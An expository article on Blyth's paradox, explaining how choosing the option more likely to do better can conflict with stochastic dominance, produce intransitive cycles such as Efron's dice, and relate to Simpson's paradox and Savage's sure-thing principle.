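# Blyth's paradox: choosing the option more likely to do better

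## The rule, and how it can mislead between two options

Blyth's paradox concerns a rule for choosing among options whose results depend on chance: take the option that will probably do better. The rule seems sensible and is exactly right for some purposes, but it can also select an option that is worse by almost any other standard. With three options, it can rank them in a circle, or change which one it selects when another is removed.

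The statistician Colin Blyth published two papers on such puzzles in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1972. *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle* deals with comparisons that go one way within each of two groups and the other way in the combined data. According to its abstract, it also gives an example where Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a principle of rational choice, does not apply. The companion paper, *Some Probability Paradoxes in Choice from Among Random Alternatives*, is about the rule.

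### The terms, and two rules

A random alternative is an option whose result is a number determined by chance, such as a gamble, an investment, or a medical treatment scored by how well the patient does. We call the results of two such options X and Y. X and Y are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, as with rolls of two separate dice. Two bets on the same die roll are usually not independent.

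The expected value of an alternative is its average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability: p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ and so on. Birnbaum (2001) notes that before 1738, scholars held that a rational person should choose between gambles by expected value. The later standard is expected utility. If U(x) is the value a person gives to ending up with x, the expected utility of an alternative X is the average of U(X). Someone for whom a second million matters much less than the first can therefore consistently turn down a gamble with a higher expected value.

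Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions. Y dominates X if, for every level, Y is at least as likely as X to exceed it, and for at least one level Y is more likely to. If Y dominates X, everyone who prefers more to less gets a higher expected utility from Y. Many pairs of options can't be ranked this way, because one is more likely to exceed a low level and the other is more likely to exceed a high one.

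The rule has two versions, both based on the probability of doing better. The win probability of X against Y is P(X > Y), the probability that X's result is higher. Under the pairwise rule, a person prefers whichever of two options has the higher win probability against the other. If ties are impossible, that option wins more than half the time. Statisticians call this relation "stochastic precedence". Under the whole-menu rule, a person chooses the option most likely to give the best result of all those available.

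With only two options, the pairwise and whole-menu rules agree. With three they can conflict, as De Santis, Malinovsky and Spizzichino (2019) show in *Stochastic precedence and minima among dependent variables*. Their example is about smallest results, but it works equally well for largest ones. One option pays a sure 0.51. Each of the other two pays an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The sure option beats each of them with probability 0.51, so the pairwise rule favours it both times. It comes top of all three only if it beats both at once, which has probability 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. Each of the other two comes top with probability about 0.37, so the whole-menu rule puts the sure option last.

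A large field favors variable options because a middling result beats one opponent often enough but seldom beats everybody. *Leading the field* (2014) gives general conditions under which the more variable option is more likely to come out best even though every pair is evenly matched. An argument for choosing the option more likely to win a pairwise comparison is therefore not automatically an argument for choosing the option most likely to be best overall, or vice versa.

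### What the pairwise rule ignores

The pairwise rule is natural when a prize goes to whoever does best, by any margin. Ghosh and Nanda (2021), in *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables*, give the example of a game won by the player with more points. They say expected value is the right comparison if the players instead add up their points over a great many rounds. A racecourse bettor needs the whole-menu version, since the bet pays only if the horse beats the entire field. Butler et al. (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, imagine a fund manager who picks whichever of two portfolios is more likely to bring the higher outcome. That could be quite sensible if the manager's bonus depends on beating a rival fund.

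The rule is also technically attractive because it depends only on the order of the results. De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013), in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence*, point out that stretching or squeezing the scale does not affect the relation between the options, as long as higher results stay higher. This suits medicine, where a doctor may be able to say that one patient did better than another but not by how much.

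The pairwise rule ignores how much better one option does than the other. Suppose one option pays a sure 3, and the other pays 100 with probability 0.49 and nothing otherwise. The sure 3 does better with probability 0.51, so the rule favours it, although the gamble pays 49 on average. The rule would still favour the sure 3 if the prize were a million instead of 100.

The rule can also favour the riskier option. Ghosh and Nanda compare a sure 999 points with a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The pairwise rule favours the gamble, which risks 999 points to gain one more and has an expected value of 600.

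An identity makes plain what has gone missing:

E(X) − E(Y) = P(X > Y) × (average margin when X wins) − P(Y > X) × (average margin when Y wins).

With X as the gamble and Y as the sure 999, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 999, or −399. The pairwise rule compares only the two probabilities and ignores the two margins. Ghosh and Nanda propose ordering options by comparing the two products, which is equivalent to comparing expected values as long as the averages are finite. They present their ordering as an improvement on expected value for options that are not independent, but the identity holds for those options too.

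Their other proposal, a real compromise, shrinks every margin d to d/(1 + d) before averaging, so that a huge margin counts for little more than a large one. This ordering favours the sure 999 in the example above. But if the gamble pays 1,100 with probability 0.9, the ordering favours the gamble, even though the gamble's expected value is only 990.

Someone who likes the pairwise rule can answer that expected value does not settle the choice either. A person who badly needs 3 and has little use for 100 may reasonably take the sure 3. Ghosh and Nanda's own numbers can also support the rule. If 999 points are worth only 1 to somebody and 1,000 points are worth 1,000, the gamble is worth 600 on average, against 1 for the 999 points. Against the rule, Cherry remarks in *Apple Pie Paradox*, a handout based on a summary of a talk Blyth gave in November 1972, that a diner might disregard a small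 gap in probability, 0.51 against 0.49, when the gap in enjoyment is 1 against 5.

This defence works whenever Y does not stochastically dominate X and the two have different distributions, because there is then some level that X is more likely than Y to exceed. A person who cares enough about exceeding that level will get a higher expected utility from X. So a conflict with expected value shows only that the pairwise rule does not suit everybody. A conflict with stochastic dominance would be much worse, because no utility function U that rises with the result could then justify the choice.

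### Almost always ahead, and still dominated

According to Saari (1986) in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, Blyth found that X can beat Y with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, even though X is stochastically smaller than Y.

One roll of a fair die is enough to show how the rule can mislead. If the die lands on k, option Y pays k + 0.5. Option X pays k + 1, except when k is 6, when it pays only 1.

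| Roll k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X pays | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Y pays | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Higher | X | X | X | X | X | Y |

X wins on five rolls out of six, so the pairwise rule strongly favours it. But Y dominates X when their distributions are considered separately. X pays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and Y pays 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 or 6.5, with probability 1/6 for each amount. Y's distribution is therefore X's shifted up by 0.5, and the expected values are 3.5 for X and 4 for Y.

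The two comparisons match the payments differently. The win probability compares X's and Y's payments on the same roll, and X wins by 0.5 on many rolls but loses by 5.5 on one. To check dominance, one can sort each option's payments from lowest to highest and compare the two lists in order, which puts Y ahead by 0.5 at every position.

A die with more faces makes the conflict more extreme. With n equally likely faces, let X pay k + 1, or 1 when k is n, and let Y pay k + 0.5 as before. X wins with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 99 percent for a hundred faces and approaches 1 as n grows, yet Y's distribution is still X's shifted up by 0.5. The probability can't reach 1, because if X were higher on every roll, it would exceed every level that Y exceeded, and Y could not dominate it.

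Ghosh and Nanda give a continuous version, a variant of an example they credit to Blyth, in which Y again dominates X. Both results lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, X beats Y by at most ε; otherwise, Y beats X by more than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, X wins 99 times in 100 but by no more than 0.01, while Y's rare wins are by more than 0.99.

Whether X is a foolish choice depends on what the chooser gets to keep. Someone who will be paid in money should take Y, whatever their attitude to risk. Someone playing for a prize against an opponent who already holds Y, on the same roll, should take X and will win five times in six. In that contest, the number on the ticket matters to the player only as a means of winning the prize.

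### Why the options must be dependent

In all these examples, the two options depend on the same chance event. The conflict cannot arise when the options are independent because, as De Santis and colleagues note in their 2019 paper, the dominant option then wins at least as often as it loses.

Suppose Y dominates X and the two are independent. Let Z be a third option with the same distribution as X and independent of it. X and Z are equally likely to beat each other, so X beats Z at most half the time. Whatever value X takes, Y is no more likely than Z to fall below it, so X also beats Y at most half the time.

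The die shows how much the link between the options matters. Keep both lists of payments, with a probability of 1/6 for each, and change only how the results go together:

| Link between the results | Chance that X beats Y |
| --- | --- |
| One die, X pays k + 1 (or 1 on a six), Y pays k + 0.5 | 5/6 |
| Separate dice for X and Y | 5/12 |
| One die, X pays k, Y pays k + 0.5 | 0 |

Y dominates X in every row because dominance depends only on each option's own distribution. The win probability depends on the joint distribution, which gives how often each result of X occurs together with each result of Y.

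Medical statisticians meet the same difference when they ask whether a treatment works. They can compare a treated patient with a different, untreated patient, or they can ask whether the same patient would do better with the treatment than without it. The answers can disagree, which *Who's Winning?* (2026) discusses as Hand's paradox. In a hypothetical example in *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), the treatment wins the comparison between separate patients with odds of 1.86 to 1, or about 65 percent of the time, but wins within the same patient only 31 percent of the time.

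*Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* treats the within-patient figure as the relevant one for individual benefit and concludes that the treatment harms most patients. That is a fair description of the 31 percent, but the die example shows that it is not enough reason to refuse the treatment. A treatment that leaves 69 percent of patients slightly worse off and 31 percent far better off may well be worth having. Also, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so an ordinary trial reveals only the two separate distributions and usually cannot establish the within-patient win probability.

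## Three options: cycles and changes of favourite

If two options are independent, the pairwise rule never favours a stochastically dominated option. With three independent options, the rule can fail in another way, by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

The economists David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy devised an example with three independent portfolios, which Butler et al. retell. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

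| Portfolio | Pays | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | 3 |
| B | always 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 2 | 3 |

A beats B whenever A pays 4, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C pays 2, which also has probability 2/3. C beats A whenever C pays 5, or when C pays 2 and A pays 1, which has probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

Someone who follows the pairwise rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a cycle, and it violates transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

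All three comparisons are correct. A fund manager whose bonus depends on beating one rival should hold A if the rival holds B, B if the rival holds C, and C if the rival holds A. It would be a mistake to infer that A has the advantage over C because A has it over B and B has it over C. C usually pays only 2, which loses to B's 3 but still beats A when A does badly.

### Votes and dice

The Marquis de Condorcet described a similar cycle in majority voting in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

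The portfolios have the same structure if we treat each combination of results as a bloc of voters, who rank the portfolios by what they pay:

| A pays | B pays | C pays | Probability | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4/9 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2/9 | C, A, B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2/9 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1/9 | C, B, A |

A win probability is then a share of the vote. A gets 6/9 against B, B gets 6/9 against C, and C gets 5/9 against A. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) use this analogy in *The voting paradox … with a single voter* to argue that a single person comparing risky options can run into Condorcet's problem.

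The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła found the cycle among independent options in 1959, thirteen years before Blyth's papers. Their application was to the strength of steel bars: bars of type A may usually be stronger than bars of type B, B than C, and C than A. Their short note did not mention dice, according to Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*. The statistician Bradley Efron invented the best-known dice a few years later, and Martin Gardner made them famous in his *Mathematical Games* column in 1970. Efron's four dice have these faces:

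- A: 4 on four faces and 0 on two
- B: 3 on every face
- C: 6 on two faces and 2 on four
- D: 5 on three faces and 1 on three

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. If an opponent picks a die first, you can always pick one that will win two times in three. The portfolios are the first three of these dice, with 1 in place of 0 and 5 in place of 6. These substitutions don't change the order of the results, so every win probability stays the same.

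### How strong a cycle can be

The strength of a cycle can be measured by the smallest of its win probabilities. In the portfolios this is 5/9, or about 0.556, and a small adjustment to the probabilities raises it. If A pays 4 and C pays 2, each with probability p, then A beats B with probability p, and B beats C with probability p. C loses to A only if C pays 2 while A pays 4, so C beats A with probability 1 − p². All three win probabilities are equal when p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

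No three independent options can do better. The limit rises with more options, and *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) credits Trybuła and other mathematicians of the 1960s with working out the first few limits and showing that they approach 3/4. The limit for n options is 1 − 1/(4cos²(π/(n + 2))), which is 0.618 for three options, 2/3 for four and about 0.692 for five. Efron's four dice therefore reach the limit for four options. Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, proved that for every fraction above 1/2 and up to the limit, there is a cycle of n dice in which each die beats the next with exactly that probability.

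Extending the portfolios to a longer chain gives an idea of where the 3/4 comes from. The chain starts with B, followed by A, which beats B, then C, which beats A, and finally B again. The high payments rise along the chain (3, 4, 5), and so do the low ones (1, 2, 3), with B's 3 counting as high at the start and low at the end. Each option therefore loses to the previous one only if it pays its low amount and the previous option pays its high amount. The probability of the high payment falls from 1 to 0, so however many steps there are, one of them must go from a probability of at least 1/2 to a probability of at most 1/2. At that step, the later option loses with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so it wins with probability at most 3/4.

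Options that depend on the same chance event can form stronger cycles. Each possible outcome can satisfy at most two of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three win probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/3, a limit that Condorcet's three-voter example reaches.

### How common cycles are

Most sets of three options do not cycle. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* (Butler, 2020) puts the share of cycles at up to 1 in 56 for lotteries with three equally likely payments. Three voters with random rankings produce a Condorcet cycle about three times as often, in 1 in 18 cases.

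A direct count agrees with Butler's figure. Nine different amounts can be divided among three such lotteries in 280 ways, and five of these divisions produce a cycle. If the amounts are the numbers 1 to 9, the lotteries in all five cycles have nearly equal expected values, between 4.67 and 5.33.

Larger dice follow the same pattern. Conrey and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of three 50-sided dice with faces from 1 to 50 and found only three cycles. *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) explains that cycles are rare because, when the totals of the faces are unconstrained, the die with the larger total almost always beats the other.

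Cycles become common once the totals are equal. Conrey and colleagues listed all 32 six-sided dice that have faces from 1 to 6 and a total of 21. Of the 2,333 sets of three with no ties, 577, or about a quarter, form cycles. *Exact probabilities for three and four dice in the balanced uniform model* (2023) calculates that equal averages raise the share to 24 percent even for three-sided dice. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022) proves that, for random dice with many sides and equal totals, knowing that A beats B and B beats C gives almost no information about whether A beats C.

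So the pairwise rule is most likely to cycle when the options have nearly equal expected values. But it can also cycle when they are far apart. Raising portfolio C's top payment from 5 to 5,000, for example, would not change the cycle.

### Choosing by a single sample

Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, studied a person who compares two options by trying each of them once and preferring whichever turned out better. The person takes fresh samples for every comparison. Applied to the portfolios, the pairwise rule always produces a cycle, but this procedure does so only some of the time. The samples may favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, or they may favour the reverse in all three comparisons. The probability of a cycle is

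(2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9) = 24/81 = 8/27, or about 0.30.

Rubinstein and Segal proved that, if ties are impossible, no three independent options give a higher figure. Their worst case is the three portfolios with every payment reduced by 1.

The bound is not far above 1/4, the probability of a cycle when the three options have identical distributions and each comparison is therefore a coin toss. Rubinstein and Segal also considered a person who has several transitive rankings in mind and draws one at random for each comparison. That person's choices can cycle with probability up to 1/3. They concluded that a low rate of cycles in an experiment doesn't prove that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes, because people who sample and have no fixed preferences would also cycle fairly rarely.

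### Blyth's pies

The whole-menu rule can't produce a cycle on any one menu, because it ranks the options by their probability of coming out best. Its weakness is that these probabilities change with the menu. With all three portfolios available, A comes out best with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9, so the rule selects A. If B is withdrawn, it selects C.

Whenever the pairwise rule cycles among three options, withdrawing one of them can change the favourite. Whichever option a person chooses from the three, one of the others beats it, so if the third is withdrawn, the rule favours the option that beats the original choice. Blyth's pie example shows that the favourite can change even when there is no cycle.

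A diner scores pies for enjoyment from 1 to 6. In Cherry's version of the example, apple pie always scores 3. Blueberry pie scores 1 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. Cherry pie scores 2 with probability 0.56, and 4 or 6 with probability 0.22 each. The scores are independent. The table gives each pie's probability of being the best one available.

| Pies available | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry pie |
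| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.2856 | 0.3822 | 0.3322 |
| Apple and blueberry | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Apple and cherry | 0.56 | – | 0.44 |
| Blueberry and cherry | – | 0.3822 | 0.6178 |

Under the pairwise rule, apple beats both cherry and blueberry, and cherry beats blueberry, so the order is transitive. The whole-menu rule reverses this order, ranking blueberry first, cherry second and apple third. Average enjoyment gives a third order, with cherry first at 3.32, then apple at 3.00 and blueberry at 2.96.

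Apple pie does badly on the full menu for the same reason as the sure 0.51 in the earlier example. It has to beat both rivals, which has probability 0.51 × 0.56. Blueberry does better because only a cherry pie that scores 6 can beat it when it scores 5. When it scores 1 it comes last, but that is no worse than coming second, since only first place counts.

In the table, apple is best only when blueberry scores 1 and cherry scores 2. If apple sells out, cherry becomes the best pie on all those occasions, so its probability of being best rises by apple's full 0.2856, to 0.6178, while blueberry's stays at 0.3822. A diner who follows the whole-menu rule will therefore order blueberry from the full menu, but switch to cherry if there is no apple, or to apple if there is no cherry. In an election, apple and cherry would split the vote, giving blueberry the most first preferences even though it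 would lose to either rival head to head.

### Do people choose this way?

Butler et al. ran an experiment to test whether people's preferences cycle over lotteries of this kind. They gave 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick 11 triples of independent lotteries, each lottery with three equally likely payments. For each triple, the students chose between the lotteries in every pair and ranked all three. They repeated this after an unrelated task. Each student was then paid according to one randomly drawn question.

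In one triple of lotteries, the payoffs fall in the same order as the portfolios' results. Lottery A paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, B paid a sure £10, and C paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. The win probabilities are therefore the same as for the portfolios: A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. The averages differ, at £11 for A, £10 for B and £12.33 for C, because the design gave riskier lotteries higher averages.

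Excluding one control triple, 26.5 percent of the sets of three choices formed a cycle. In the triple just described, about 60 percent did, which is more than either of the random procedures that Rubinstein and Segal studied can produce. But most cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the pairwise rule predicts: 19 percent of the sets cycled in that opposite direction and 7 percent in the predicted one. In the £10 triple, the most common pattern was to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which contradicts the pairwise rule in all three choices.

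The rankings don't fit the whole-menu rule either. In the same triple, A is the most likely to pay best, with probability 4/9, and the sure £10 is the least likely, with 2/9. Yet the students ranked the sure £10 first 48.5 percent of the time and A only 34 percent. They did respond to the menu. They chose C over the sure £10 in 129 of 200 direct choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases the same student ranked the sure £10 above C when A was also on the list.

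The data can contain cycles even if nobody's preferences do. The students gave the same answer to a repeated pair only 68 percent of the time, so some cycles could be due to slips. Pooling the students' answers can also produce cycles. If three groups of students hold the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, the majority choices cycle although every student's preferences are transitive.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, tried to separate true preferences from errors. His model assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same between the two rounds, so any changed answer must come from an error. If people err with probability e on a question, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 18 percent of answers change, the implied error rate is 10 percent. The model then uses the error rates to estimate how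 many people truly hold each of the eight possible patterns of preference.

The results count against both transitive preferences and the pairwise rule. A model with only transitive preferences fitted significantly worse in 8 of the 11 triples. In three of them, including the £10 triple, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of true cycles running opposite to those the pairwise rule predicts, with estimated shares of 51, 34 and 38 percent. The average share over all the triples was 18 percent.

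The pairwise rule's cycle had significant support in only two triples, and the rule doesn't predict a cycle in one of those. In the £10 triple, 26 students showed the opposite cycle in both rounds and none showed the rule's. Butler accepted in his reply that the evidence for the opposite cycles was more convincing.

The 51 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because Birnbaum's model fitted that triple poorly. Between the first and second rounds, 33 students stopped showing the opposite cycle and only 13 started. The ranking task between the rounds, which forced students to put the lotteries in a transitive order, may have changed some of their minds.

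One explanation for the opposite cycles is regret theory, in which people give disproportionate weight to large differences between what they got and what they could have had. The pairwise rule ignores the size of the difference, so it makes sense that the two produce cycles in opposite directions. But Birnbaum's analysis shows that models of this type produce the opposite cycle in the £10 triple only if people match the payments as though both lotteries depended on the same draw. The lotteries were independent, so the students would have had to compare the payments position by position on the screen.

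Later experiments with the same kind of lotteries found fewer cycles. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each choice 60 times to each of 22 people, using four of the triples that had produced the most cycles. Seven people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, but only one followed the pairwise rule's cycle. A larger follow-up in 2023 tested the same four triples on 220 students and estimated the rate of true cycles at 3 percent, with about 1 percent in the rule's direction and 2 percent in the other. In that experiment one draw of a coloured marble settled both lotteries, which should have made it easier to see which one would usually pay more. Nobody has established why the rate fell so far. The follow-up was much shorter than the 2021 experiment, and it also included choices in which one lottery was plainly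 better, which may have led students to compare the options differently.

Cyclic preferences may still be real in other settings. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) used response times to reanalyse two experiments with different lotteries. People choose slowly and make most of their errors when they are nearly indifferent, so cycles caused by error should include some slow choices. But 54 percent of the cycles in one experiment and 90 percent in the other consisted entirely of fast choices. The most frequent cycles seem to have a cause other than the pairwise rule. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, until they had given up so much that they preferred the lottery they had started from.

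## Simpson's paradox and the sure-thing principle

Withdrawing one of three options can change which of the others is the favourite. Blyth's other 1972 paper is about how the favourite can also change when there are only two options and separate groups of cases are combined.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom received treatment f and half treatment g. The table gives the number who recovered.

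| Patients | Treatment f | Treatment g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe cases | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Mild cases | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All cases | 73 of 100 (73%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

Treatment g has the higher recovery rate among severe cases and among mild cases, but f has the higher rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, credits Blyth with the name, which refers to a short 1951 paper by the statistician E. H. Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the phenomenon further back, to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel wrote a textbook exercise on it in 1934 using real tuberculosis death rates. In 1910 the rate was lower in Richmond than in New York among black residents and among white residents, but higher in Richmond overall. Savage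 told Blyth about that example.

Each overall rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by the shares of severe and mild cases:

f: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 73%

g: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%

Most patients given f had mild cases, from which people usually recover under either treatment, and most patients given g had severe ones. If the share of severe cases were the same for both treatments, g's 10-point lead in each group would also be its lead overall, so a reversal requires the shares to differ.

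The reversal can be extreme when the weights are very unequal. Blyth's limits, which an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces, imply that g could be twice as successful as f in both groups and still almost never succeed overall, while f succeeds nearly half the time. This requires g to cure every mild case and f to cure half of them, neither to cure more than a tiny fraction of severe cases, and nearly all the mild cases to get f.

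Which figures a doctor should follow depends on why the groups differ. If the patients' condition was already severe or mild before treatment, the doctor should compare how the two treatments would do on the same mixture of patients. Among the hospital's 100 severe and 100 mild cases, g would cure 55 percent and f 45 percent. But suppose "severe" means that the patient developed a complication caused by the treatment, which happens to 90 percent of patients given g and 10 percent of those given f. Then the overall rates are the right guide, and f is much better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the statistics alone aren't enough to distinguish these situations.

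### Blyth's guessing game

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage wrote that he knew of no other principle of this kind that "finds such ready acceptance", except possibly the assumption that preferences form an ordering, which includes transitivity.

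Blyth showed how to turn any example of Simpson's paradox into an apparent counterexample to the sure-thing principle. Suppose the 200 hospital records are on cards in a box. If you choose option f, you draw cards, replacing each one, until you draw one for a patient who received f. You win a dollar if that patient recovered. Option g is the same, except that you draw until you reach a patient who received g.

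If you knew that the card you were betting on was a severe case, you would prefer g, which would win 20 percent of the time against 10 percent for f. If you knew it was a mild case, you would again prefer g, by 90 percent to 80. The sure-thing principle then seems to require you to choose g even when you don't know which kind of case it is. But overall, g wins only 27 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for f. Blyth concluded that the principle does not apply to options that involve a sequence of operations, such as drawing until a certain kind of card turns up.

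The argument for g goes wrong by treating "the card is a severe case" as a single event. The card you would bet on under f is a different card from the one you would bet on under g, and either could be severe or mild. If the draws are independent, there are four possibilities:

| Card under f | Card under g | Probability | f wins | g wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | Severe | 0.09 | 10% | 20% |
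| Severe | Mild | 0.01 | 10% | 90% |
| Mild | Severe | 0.81 | 80% | 20% |
| Mild | Mild | 0.09 | 80% | 90% |

Option g is better in three of the four rows, but the remaining row has probability 0.81. The argument for g is based only on the first and last rows, where the two cards are equally severe.

Malinas (2001), in *Simpson's Paradox*, calls such counterexamples spurious. He compares two ways of sorting the cards into two boxes. If one box holds the severe cases and the other the mild ones, and the player chooses only between f and g, then g is better whichever box the card comes from, so the sure-thing principle applies and the player should choose g. If one box holds the f cases and the other the g cases, the player is in effect choosing a box and should choose f, as in Blyth's game.

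Malinas is right that a player in Blyth's game would not have the preferences that the principle needs, but his reason, that news about the group would not change the odds, is mistaken. A player who learns only that the f card is a severe case should cut f's chance of winning from 73 percent to 10, and so prefer g, which has a 27 percent chance. If the player learns instead that the f card is mild, f is preferable, by 80 percent to 27. News about the g card also favours f in one case and g in the other, so g is never preferable both when a card is severe and when it is mild.

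### What the principle requires

In *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a simpler difficulty, with no sequence of draws. He changed Savage's story so that the election is for mayor and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Suppose the businessman gains 10 from buying, whoever wins, but loses 100 if the Democrat wins. Once he knows the result, he should buy, whoever won. But if buying beforehand raises the Democrat's chances from 40 to 60 percent, he can expect to lose 50 if he buys (10 − 60) and only 40 if he doesn't.

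Jeffrey restricted the principle to choices that do not tend to make the event more or less likely, with the event probabilistically independent of the choice. This restriction excludes both the mayoral election and Blyth's game.

Pearl calls the restriction "overkill" because a choice can be associated with an event without affecting it. Suppose patients choose their own treatment and the sickest tend to choose g. Choosing g is then evidence that a patient's case is severe, but it doesn't make the case severe. Pearl requires only that the choice between f and g not affect the event's probability. Under that condition, the overall results of f and g are averages with the same weights, so an option that is better in both groups must be better overall, and the patient should take g.

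Pearl's objection is weaker when a doctor decides. Past records may show that severe cases usually received g, but the doctor can still regard the severity of the next patient's illness as independent of the upcoming decision. The two conditions differ when a person's own choice is evidence about their existing situation.

Blyth's game fails Pearl's condition as well as Jeffrey's. The probability that the card is a severe case is 0.1 if the player chooses f and 0.9 if the player chooses g.

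The condition concerns the sizes of the groups, which an act can change by moving people from one group to another. Suppose one group scores 4, 8 and 9, and another scores 1 and 2. Moving the person who scores 4 raises the first group's average from 7 to 8.5 and the second's from 1.5 to about 2.3, although nobody's score has changed. Pearl notes that better detection of disease can likewise raise average survival in both the healthy group and the sick group, even if treatment is no better, because it moves people with early disease from the healthy group to the sick group.

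In December 2015 Blyth told Pearl that Savage had at first been concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl insists that it is. Both positions are defensible, because Savage had two versions of the principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) explains that he treated the businessman's reasoning as an informal motivation and built his theory on formal postulates. In that theory, an act assigns a result to every possible state of the world, and an event is a set of states, so the choice of an act cannot affect whether an event occurs. "The card I bet on is a severe case" is not an event in this sense, because its truth can depend on whether the player chooses f or g. The game therefore refutes the informal version, if one applies it without restriction, but not the postulates.

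### The pairwise rule with groups

The pairwise rule can also favor one treatment in each group and the other overall. With recovery scored as 1 and failure as 0, we can compare a random f patient with a random g patient. Among severe cases, the g patient has the higher score with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the f patient with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probabilities are the same among mild cases, at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for g and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for f. Overall, however, the f patient has the higher score with probability 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.5329, and the g patient with probability 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.0729.

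This is Simpson's paradox again. When the only possible results are success and failure, the difference between the two win probabilities always equals the difference between the success rates. Here that difference is 0.10 in each group and 0.46 overall. The pairwise rule therefore picks the option with the higher success rate, so its choice can't reverse unless the weights are unequal.

With more than two possible results, the comparison can reverse even when the weights are equal. In the earlier cycle of three portfolios, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The A mixture holds portfolio A if a fair coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. The B mixture holds B on heads and C on tails. Since A beats B, and two independent copies of C are evenly matched, one might expect the A mixture to win more often.

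If each mixture has its own coin, there are four equally likely combinations. The A mixture's lead is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing.

| A mixture holds | B mixture holds | A mixture's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | +1/3 |
| A | C | −1/9 |
| C | B | −1/3 |
| C | C | 0 |

The average lead is −1/36, so the B mixture wins more often. It wins 16 times in 36, loses 15 and ties 5.

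The reversal comes from the two middle rows, which compare A with C and C with B. Unequal weights do not cause it, because both mixtures hold C with probability 1/2. If the leads were differences in average payment, those two rows would always add up to A's lead over B, and the mixture would preserve the order. Here they add up to −4/9, while A's lead over B is +1/3. Every cycle of three independent options allows such a reversal, which occurs when the two options with the smallest lead between them are each mixed half and half with the third. The independence axiom of expected utility theory forbids these reversals.

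The reversal disappears if the same coin flip decides both mixtures. On heads, the comparison is between A and B, and A leads by 1/3. On tails, both mixtures give C, so neither has an advantage. The A mixture therefore leads by 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

The same reasoning works for any event that is common to both options and unaffected by the choice. The overall lead of f over g is the average of its leads when the event occurs and when it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case. If f leads in both cases, it must lead overall, so the pairwise rule applied this way respects the sure-thing principle. The result with separate coins doesn't violate the principle either, because two coins have four joint outcomes and the A mixture trails in two of them.

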